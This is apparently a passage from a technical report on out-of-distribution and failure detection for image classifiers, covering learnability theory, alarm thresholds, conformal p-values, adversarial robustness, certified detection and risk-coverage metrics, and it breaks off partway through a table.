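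Suppose the model wrongly describes the familiar values as N(μ,1), with μ far below zero. Larger values then get lower densities, so the model ranks inputs just as the ratio does. As μ goes to −∞, the model's description of the data becomes arbitrarily bad, but its AUROC approaches the best possible value. This happens only because the outside values lie to the right of the familiar ones. If they followed N(−2,1), the same model would have an AUROC of 0.08.

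The conflict between fitting the training data and detecting unfamiliar inputs also appears with real data. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis score's covariance matrix with one that gives every direction the same variance. As they did so, the Gaussian model behind the score fitted ImageNet less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The loss of a modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet worked fairly well as a score for detecting iNaturalist images but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct the textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

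### What the theory allows

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can be sure of learning a good detector. Its error is

risk = (1 − α) · (share of familiar inputs rejected) + α · (share of outside inputs accepted)

where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. The algorithm knows a list of possible pairs of familiar and outside distributions, but not which pair it faces. Detection is *learnable* if, for every pair on the list, enough examples bring the risk as close as desired to that of the best available detector, with as high a probability as desired.

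If the familiar and OOD distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect. Fang and colleagues proved that detection may be unlearnable even without overlap, if the algorithm must choose from a set of rules of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it may be unlearnable even with no limit on the rules, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps and the OOD inputs might lie in any of them. If half of all inputs are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an average risk below 25% for every pair of non-overlapping distributions.

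Further assumptions change the answer. The original paper required a fixed number of examples to be enough for every pair on the list. Garov and Chaudhuri also considered a weaker kind of learning, in which the number may depend on the pair.

| Assumption | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups do not overlap | No | No |
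| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Only with a limit on the size of the familiar region |
| They do not overlap, and one group's density changes gradually | Yes | Only with a limit on the size of the familiar region |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

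If the minimum distance τ between familiar and outside inputs is known, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an outside input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples fill the familiar region. This method resembles a nearest-neighbour detector.

But the required number of examples can be enormous. If familiar images were spread evenly through a ball of radius 2τ in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images, covering the ball would take at least 2³⁰⁷² examples. Real photographs occupy a much smaller part of that space. Comparing features instead of pixels also reduces the number of dimensions, but the features of familiar and unfamiliar images must then be at least the minimum distance apart. This assumption failed in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, where the features of dogs and cats overlapped.

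These impossibility results concern guarantees for every pair on a list, including pairs that may never occur. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some of the conditions behind the results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. An engineer cannot tell from the theory whether a particular system's inputs have these properties.

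### How useful is an imperfect detector?

The strong results on far OOD inputs are good evidence that detectors can be useful. An engineer whose camera mostly captures either known objects or completely different scenes might reasonably accept the errors that remain at ASH's AUROC of 0.96. But the inputs have to be far from the training data by the detector's measure, which can differ greatly from what a person would expect, as the accepted black images show.

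Larger pretrained networks also help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DINOv2 features with a simple linear classifier beat a network trained only on ImageNet in every comparison. As with CLIP, part of such gains may come from overlap between the pretraining data and the test. Li and colleagues saw a sudden jump on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes. On NINCO, however, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between classes that were in the pretraining data and classes that were not. Neither size nor accuracy is enough for good detection, since they also found that some of the most accurate networks, including several based on CLIP, were surprisingly poor at it.

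The scores can be useful even though they don't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Large distances and uncertain predictions often accompany unfamiliar inputs, and Li and colleagues accept that this can produce reasonable benchmark results. However, the strength of the connection varies with the network and the kind of unfamiliar input. An engineer can measure it for inputs like those the system is likely to meet, preferably from several sources not used to build the detector, but the result may not hold for kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody thought to include.

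## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

AUROC summarises a score over all thresholds, but a detector in use needs a single threshold. Engineers usually choose it from in-distribution inputs alone, because they have plenty of these and few examples of the OOD inputs the detector might meet. A common choice is the value that accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, trading off false alarms against missed OOD inputs would require OOD data as well.

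### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. If FPR95 (the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold) is 60%, the detector catches 40 OOD inputs, so about 7% of its 535 alarms are correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate is α and the detector catches a share β of the OOD inputs, then

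share of alarms that are right = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, 47% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. The original detector's AUROC and FPR95 would be the same with 100 OOD inputs as with 1,000, so an engineer cannot predict from benchmark results alone how many alarms will be false.

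Such a detector may still be worth having if checking 535 inputs takes little effort and missing an OOD input does a lot of harm. But even with 495 false alarms, 60 of the 9,465 inputs the system accepts are still OOD, so the OOD share falls only from 1% to 0.6%.

### Tuning on known problems

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples of possible problems help in choosing a threshold. Their detectors flag a classifier's wrong answers, whether or not the input is OOD. They applied four scores to six image classifiers and tested each of the 24 combinations on nine problems: three sets of new classes, three kinds of covariate shift and three kinds of deliberately altered images.

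Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included examples of the problem being tested. Adding examples of the other eight problems made the thresholds worse. When the tuning images didn't include the tested problem, using in-distribution images alone worked better than adding the other eight. In-distribution images can be used to tune a threshold because classifiers make mistakes on them too.

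Examples of other problems may not help, partly because scores respond very differently to different changes. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors for a network trained on handwritten digits. For digits with inverted colours, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 1.00 and a nearest-neighbour score had 0.00. For digits with added noise, the figures were 0.66 and 0.48.

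The recommendation to use in-distribution images alone also depends on how Dang and colleagues picked the threshold. They maximised the *g-mean*:

g-mean = √(share of wrong answers flagged × share of right answers accepted)

In the example with 10,000 inputs, if the detector should flag the OOD inputs and accept the rest, the g-mean is √(0.40 × 0.95) = 0.62. A threshold that caught 80% of the OOD inputs and accepted 80% of the ordinary ones would have a g-mean of 0.80, but it would raise 1,980 false alarms to catch 80 OOD inputs, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. The g-mean doesn't account for how common OOD inputs are. An engineer who knows roughly how often they occur, and how harmful a miss and a false alarm are, can use that information to set the threshold instead.

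### Conformal p-values

A threshold from held-out data can come with a proof about false alarms. In the method that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse, the engineer sets aside n in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the network or the score. These form the *calibration set*. The *conformal p-value* of a new input x with confidence score s(x) is

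p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 calibration scores are at or below the new input's score, p is 3/100 = 0.03. The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, so it raises one for this input at α = 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the input is in-distribution, because that probability also depends on the OOD inputs.

The proof that the false-alarm rate is at most α takes only a few steps. Suppose the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set. The n + 1 scores are then *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so

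P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, five of the 100 equally likely ranks cause an alarm. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

This proof works for any network and any score, however bad. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the bound and catch only 5% of OOD inputs. A density model that assigns higher probability to house numbers than to its own training images would also satisfy it, and might catch none of the house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* notes that a poorer generative model should cause its detector to miss more OOD inputs but not to raise more false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also notes that controlling false alarms on safe inputs does not limit the share of unsafe inputs a detector misses.

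The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For a single calibration set, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. At α = 0.05, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration inputs and 0.2 points with 9,999. Bates and colleagues show how to enlarge the p-values so that the bound holds for, say, 99% of calibration sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, applied this kind of correction to the detectors in OpenOOD. The correction typically lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, for example from 0.907 to 0.897 for nearest neighbours on near OOD images for CIFAR-10.

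An engineer may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of ordinary inputs that set off an alarm. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard statistical method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at or below α. For m new inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

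To flag 40 of 10,000 inputs at α = 0.1, the procedure needs 40 p-values of at most 0.0004. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this requires at least 2,499 calibration inputs. With exactly 2,499, all 40 flagged inputs would have to score below every calibration input. A detector that cannot separate OOD inputs this clearly will flag few or none.

### When the ordinary inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the ordinary inputs in deployment differ from the calibration set. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for 96 combinations of model and data, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate. The actual rate on ordinary test inputs averaged 19.4% because their features varied differently from those of the training data. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave a rate of 10.0%.

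One could try to correct the threshold using the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use, but Balachandran proves a limit on how well this can work. Suppose a share π of the inputs are outliers that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs. A rule that flags a share β of these outliers also flags the same share of the ordinary inputs they resemble. With α = 0.1, it therefore flags at least this share of all inputs:

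πβ + (1 − π)αβ

The same stream of inputs could also arise without any outliers, if the ordinary inputs had drifted so that more of them looked unusual. Every alarm would then be false. To keep the false-alarm rate at α in that case, the rule must satisfy

β ≤ α / (π + (1 − π)α)

For π = 0.05, this is 69%. No rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can catch more of these outliers and still keep false alarms at 10% under the harmless drift. Doing better requires labelling some inputs or assuming what kind of change to expect.

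Some detectors adapt by storing unusual inputs as examples of OOD data, as OODD does with its dictionary. But when OOD inputs were at most 10% of the stream and arrived in bursts, Balachandran found that more than 90% of the stored examples were ordinary inputs. These made other ordinary inputs look unfamiliar, and AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates.

### Sets of labels

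*Conformal prediction* applies the ranking argument to labels. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of labels C(x) that satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where y is the true label. Take 99 labelled photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits, and record the softmax value that the network gives to each photograph's correct label. For a new photograph, compute a p-value for each possible label by ranking that label's softmax value among the 99. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds α. The true label's value is exchangeable with the other 99, so its p-value is at most α, and the set omits it, with a probability of at most α.

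If α is 0.1 and the tenth-lowest of the 99 values is 0.30, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.30. A clear image of a cat with softmax values (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) gets the set {cat}, and an image of a curled-up animal with (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) gets {cat, dog}. An image of an airplane with (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) gets {dog}, but the guarantee does not cover it because none of the three labels is correct.

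A poor score makes the sets larger but does not weaken the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at 99.5% coverage, Novello and colleagues' sets averaged 2.44 labels with softmax, 1.85 with a Mahalanobis score, and 9.57, nearly all ten classes, with a score called Gram.

The guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs. If 10% of the photographs show fog, the sets could contain the true label for 97% of the clear photographs and only 27% of the foggy ones, since 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90. If half the photographs in use were foggy, coverage would fall to 62%. The new photographs would no longer be exchangeable with the calibration set, because their true labels would more often have low softmax values.

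Reweighting can repair this under covariate shift. *ConfHit* (2026) credits Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) with extending conformal p-values to this case. Each calibration example counts with a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

instead of counting once, and so does the new input. If fog rises from 10% to 50% of photographs and nothing else changes, each foggy photograph has a weight of 5 and each clear one about 0.56. The average coverage over the new mix is then at least 90% again.

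Reweighting the calibration set requires the correct weights, which engineers usually have to estimate from unlabelled inputs. It also assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, so it cannot handle new classes or concept shift. It cannot help if the calibration set has no foggy photographs, because there are none to give more weight to. Even when reweighting works, coverage for foggy photographs alone may be below 90%.

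### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can make an OOD input look familiar to a detector, or make a familiar input cause an alarm, by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Each pixel changes very little, but an image has thousands of pixels, and the changes can all push the score in the same direction. Conformal p-values do not protect against this, because the altered inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

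Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors on images with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. ALOE, an earlier defence, trains on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers. ATD, the paper's own defence, trains a separate detector on such images and on artificial outlier features.

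| Detector | No alterations | Familiar images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector with the best result on ordinary images ranked almost every altered OOD image above every altered familiar image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that earlier defences seemed stronger because their developers tested them with smaller changes, or with changes meant to fool the classifier rather than the detector.

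Newer tests show the same weakness. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence called ROSS, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, scores each copy and takes the median, which is harder to shift than a single score. It also gives a higher final score to images whose scores stay stable across the copies, provided the median is high enough. ROSS improved AUROC on altered images by up to 0.40 over earlier methods, but adding more noise for protection makes detection worse on unaltered images.

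Images can also be altered to defeat a score based on stability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested how well scores separate altered images from clean ones across 14 models. With alterations limited to 8/255, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.023, because the alterations made the networks very confident in wrong answers. A score for how consistent the network's decision stays under small changes reached 0.73, but it fell to 0.05 when the images were also altered to keep the decision consistent. This score could still rank the remaining errors well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79, because few of these images both fooled the network and kept its decision stable. The paper did not test stronger alterations of this kind.

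The false positive rate at the threshold in use can also rise sharply when AUROC drops only slightly. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that intense alterations lowered a defended CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC by 6.72% but doubled its FPR95.

### Certified detection

Testing a detector on altered images can show only that the testers found no alteration that defeats it. A *certificate* is a proof that no such alteration exists within a stated limit. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks for which they could prove an upper limit on confidence for every image close to a given OOD image.

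They used *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the final confidence. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, which restricted the method to fairly shallow networks. The same three researchers later reported that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91%, well below that of the best classifiers, and that it did not scale to ImageNet.

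Their next method, *ProoD*, avoids most of this loss. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a separate binary detector, and only the detector needs a certificate. As in outlier exposure, the final prediction is a mixture that gives weight q to the classifier's probabilities and 1 − q to a uniform distribution, but q is now the detector's probability that the image is familiar.

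If q is at most 0.2 for every permitted alteration of an image, then with ten classes the final confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an alteration raises the classifier's own probability to its maximum of one.

ProoD also prevents confidence from approaching one far from the training data, a problem in ordinary ReLU networks. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) had already done this by adding density models to a classifier, but Meinke and colleagues note that the density models were too simple to give useful guarantees for images close to the training data.

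Each certificate covers one OOD image and only changes within the stated limit. For some images the proven upper bound on confidence may be too high to be useful, and a new kind of unfamiliar image may get high confidence without being altered. Meinke and colleagues chose not to protect familiar images, partly because doing so tends to lower accuracy, so an attacker could still alter those images to cause false alarms.

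## Do detection scores reveal which answers are wrong?

Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs of animals, 800 of them clear and 200 foggy. It is right on 95% of the clear ones and 80% of the foggy ones, so it makes 40 mistakes in each group. A perfect OOD detector that counts fog as out-of-distribution rejects all 200 foggy photographs and accepts the rest. This removes 40 of the 80 mistakes, but also 160 correct answers. The error rate among the accepted answers falls from 8% to 5%.

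A perfect *failure detector*, which flags wrong answers whatever their source, would reject the 80 mistakes and keep the 920 correct answers. The OOD detector also becomes less useful as the network improves. If better training raised accuracy in fog to 95%, the detector would still reject the same 200 photographs, discarding 190 correct answers along with 10 mistakes. The error rate among the remaining answers would be 5%, the same as without the detector.

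### Outside the distribution or outside the model's scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong. The same photograph can therefore be within one network's scope and outside another's. They argue that a safety monitor's purpose is to detect errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this.

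The distinction between in-distribution and OOD inputs also has no clear boundary when inputs change gradually. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing marks the point where the images stop being in-distribution. A set of images could be called OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen limit, but that label would depend on the model and apply only to the set as a whole. It is much easier to tell whether an answer is wrong, at least while people can still recognise the object.

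The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image, to find out how much one would help. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine outside datasets, for 27 pairs. The outside datasets covered new classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and deliberate alterations. The researchers ran every test with two networks.

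On new classes, every answer the perfect detector rejected was wrong, because the network cannot be correct there. Its median recall, the share of the network's errors that it caught, was still below 0.93, because it missed ordinary mistakes on familiar images. For the other kinds of change, recall was even lower, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on how many outside images a test contains. If a share π of the inputs belong to new classes and the network errs on a share e of the rest, a perfect OOD detector has

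recall = π / (π + (1 − π)e)

With e = 0.05, recall is 0.95 when half the inputs belong to new classes, but only 0.17 when 1% do. A system that rarely receives inputs from new classes would therefore gain much less than a benchmark with equal numbers of known-class and new-class inputs suggests.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that a detector's results for OOD inputs poorly predicted its results for errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features lie within ranges seen in training, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. Its recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision, when the researchers set the ranges using only the training images that the network classified correctly.

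In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao adopt the same target, which they call model-specific. They tested networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 36% of the images correctly, a CLIP model with a similar architecture 61%, and a larger CLIP model 88%. Rejecting every image as OOD would discard the larger CLIP model's correct answers on 88% of them, while accepting every image would let through the ResNet-50's errors on 64%.

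Changing the target also changes the threshold. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of correctly answered in-distribution inputs, rather than 95% of all in-distribution inputs. Wrong answers tend to have lower scores, so this threshold is higher, and it reduced the share of new-class inputs accepted for all five scores they tested. The reduction was largest for the maximum softmax probability, which was also generally the best of the five at finding errors on known classes, with or without covariate shift. On new classes, the best score depended on the network.

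### Risk and coverage

In *selective prediction*, a system answers an input only if its confidence score reaches a threshold τ. The *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

coverage(τ) = (number of inputs with s(x) ≥ τ) / (number of inputs)

risk(τ) = (number of wrong answers with s(x) ≥ τ) / (number of inputs with s(x) ≥ τ)

In the example with fog, the perfect OOD detector has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 5%, whereas a perfect failure detector would have zero risk at the same coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends replacing the error count with another measure of loss when some classes are much rarer than others or the task is to label every pixel.

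Lowering the threshold one input at a time traces the *risk–coverage curve*. The area under it, the *AURC*, is the average of the selective risks at equally spaced coverages, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. A lower AURC is better. The table shows the curve for the six photographs from the start of the report, in order of confidence.

| Photograph added | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all six |
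|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Right | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear dog | Right | 2/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | Wrong | 3/6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Dog in fog | Right | 4/6 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Curled-up animal | Wrong | 5/6 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Fox | Wrong | 6/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average of the selective risks, the AURC, is 0.247. If the dog in fog had scored higher than the airplane, the order would have been perfect and the AURC would have been 0.192. The difference, 0.056, is the *excess AURC*. Even a perfect order leaves some area under the curve, because full coverage includes the classifier's errors. The AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers.

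### Softmax against specialised scores

Jaeger and colleagues used the AURC to compare methods from OOD detection, uncertainty estimation, selective prediction and other fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. Their tests covered photographs of wild animals, tissue images, house numbers and the CIFAR datasets. They measured failures on ordinary test images, unseen subtypes of known classes, corrupted images and new classes. The table shows the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, of three scores for a vision transformer.

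| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, ordinary test images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Wild animals, near new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, near new classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, far new classes (CIFAR-100) | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

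No method from the literature beat the simple softmax baselines across all the tests. The main exception was far new classes, where the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis score were usually better. Results on near new classes were mixed. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the network's mistakes on familiar images, so failing to detect those mistakes did not count against a score. The specialised scores' advantage therefore applies to recognising new classes, not to catching all the errors a system would make.

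Rounding had also put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which cannot represent values extremely close to one. For two classes, the logits (20, 0) and (30, 0) both give a softmax value of exactly 1, so the score no longer ranks the second input higher. Jaeger and colleagues found such rounding errors on 82% of test images for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Using 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.95. They recommend using 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Earlier comparisons that did neither may have underestimated the softmax baseline for very confident networks.

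### How much should one confident mistake count?

Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC as the main measure for failure detection. Some of the same researchers later criticised it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. An error in position r of n counts towards the selective risk at every later position, so it adds

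(1/n) · (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the AURC. With 1,000 inputs, a mistake in first place adds about 0.0075 and one in 500th place about 0.0007, so the first counts 11 times as much.

This can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, one method had both higher accuracy and better ranking than another, yet its AURC was worse. Traub and colleagues traced this to a handful of the first method's 446 errors that happened to have very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the AURC partly measured flaws in the test data.

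Their replacement divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number of accepted ones, as in the last column of the table for the six photographs. The area under this curve is the *AUGRC*, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. If a is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

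For the six photographs, the accuracy a is 0.5 and the AUROC is 8/9, so the AUGRC is 0.153. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking with the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC. With 1,000 inputs, a mistake ranked first adds only about twice as much to the AUGRC as one ranked 500th.

Traub and colleagues repeated Jaeger and colleagues' comparison with 13 scores and found that replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. They still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, because a patient can learn from it how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. An engineer who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of answers may care about the mistakes that dominate the AURC, but could measure the risk at that coverage directly.

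### Learning to predict errors

One can also train a network to detect a classifier's errors. ConfidNet adds a small network that estimates the softmax value of the true class. If the classifier gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", its maximum softmax probability is 0.7, but the added network is trained to output 0.3. After training, it makes this estimate from the classifier's features, without the label.

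The ConfidNet paper reported better error detection, measured by AUROC, than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. AURC, which reflects both effects, was better for dropout on both datasets. ConfidNet did better than dropout on the tissue images but much worse on the wild-animal images, where its AURC was 143, compared with 62 for ordinary softmax.

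One difficulty may be that there are few mistakes to learn from. The CIFAR-10 network in Guérin and colleagues' study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Outlier exposure does not solve this problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, note that it tends to compress the network's confidence scores on familiar inputs, which makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

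Their own method creates artificial failures for systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and a record of how each pixel moves. It swaps some of the features between the two and trains the network to assign part of the probability to an extra "outlier" class. Training also penalizes the network when the combined prediction is less confident than a prediction from one input alone, which happened more often for wrong answers than for right ones on all four datasets they examined. If the combined confidence is 0.6 and the separate ones are 0.8 and 0.5, the penalty is ½(0.2 + 0) = 0.1, because only the first exceeds the combined confidence.

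The method lowered the AURC by up to 9.58% compared with the best earlier method. Among scores that need no special training, softmax had a lower AURC than the energy score and the maximum logit on three of the four datasets and did slightly worse on the fourth.

### Combining softmax with a second score

A detector can get better at recognising OOD inputs while getting worse at finding errors. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain that an OOD detector benefits from scoring the network's mistakes on familiar images more like its correct answers, since both are in-distribution. But a system that should reject every wrong answer needs scores that separate those mistakes from the correct answers.

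Their remedy, *SIRC*, starts with a softmax score S₁, whose maximum is S_max, and adds a score S₂ that is lower for unusual features:

C = −(S_max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

They set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. For a photograph with a softmax value of 0.9 and an average S₂, the exponential is 0.05 and C is −0.105, almost the same as softmax alone would give. If its S₂ is instead six standard deviations below average, the exponential is 20 and C is −2.1, which is lower than the −0.52 of a photograph with a softmax value of 0.5 and an average S₂.

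The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The threshold accepts 95% of the correct answers, and the OOD column averages nine datasets. SIRC here combines softmax with the size of the feature remainder that ViM uses.

| Score | Wrong answers on familiar images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
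| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC | 52.1% | 35.0% |

Whether the energy score is better than softmax depends on how many OOD images arrive. This network is wrong on 19% of familiar images, so among 1,000 of them the energy score accepts about 34 more mistakes than softmax, but it accepts about 8 fewer of every 100 OOD images. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the energy score is better only when more than about 420 OOD images arrive for every 1,000 familiar ones. SIRC is at least as good as either score in both columns, so its advantage does not depend on the proportion of OOD images. It is weak on inputs whose softmax value equals or rounds to S_max, because C is then zero, the highest possible score, however unusual the features are.

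In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues propose using a separate threshold for each of two scores instead of merging the scores into one. To assess such systems on familiar and OOD inputs together, they count every accepted OOD input as an error and compute the AURC using the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. The table shows this measure, multiplied by 1,000, for softmax alone and for softmax with a nearest-neighbour score.

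| Network and training | Near OOD, softmax alone | Near OOD, both scores | Far OOD, softmax alone | Far OOD, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 241 | 229 | 98 | 79 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 202 | 197 | 368 | 335 |
| CIFAR-100, SURE+ | 173 | 173 | 314 | 253 |

The second score helped much more with far OOD images than with near ones. SURE+, the paper's improved training recipe, combines stronger image alterations, a more stable optimisation method and averaging of the network's weights over time. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 82% and helped more with near OOD images than the second score did.

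The measure overstates performance because it chooses the thresholds using the test answers. Adding a second score can never make the result worse, even if that score is useless. Li and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, and tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD images instead. They measured the F1 score, which is high when the system accepts most of the familiar inputs it can answer correctly and little else. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 24.4 with softmax, 24.9 with ReAct and 26.0 with both. The best possible pair of thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. Using both scores still helped, but the unsuitable thresholds lowered F1 by far more than the second score raised it.

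### Silent, confident mistakes

Wrong answers with high confidence are the hardest for a softmax threshold to catch, because the system accepts them without warning. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked in the network's features for information that could reveal some of these errors. Near any input, the maximum softmax probability changes along only one direction in feature space. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small movements in the other 767 directions have almost no effect on it.

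Standard distance scores use those directions but were worse than softmax at finding errors. The table shows the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on 77 versions of ImageNet with covariate shift, including corrupted photographs, unusually difficult photographs and artistic renditions. All the images belong to known classes.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
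| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
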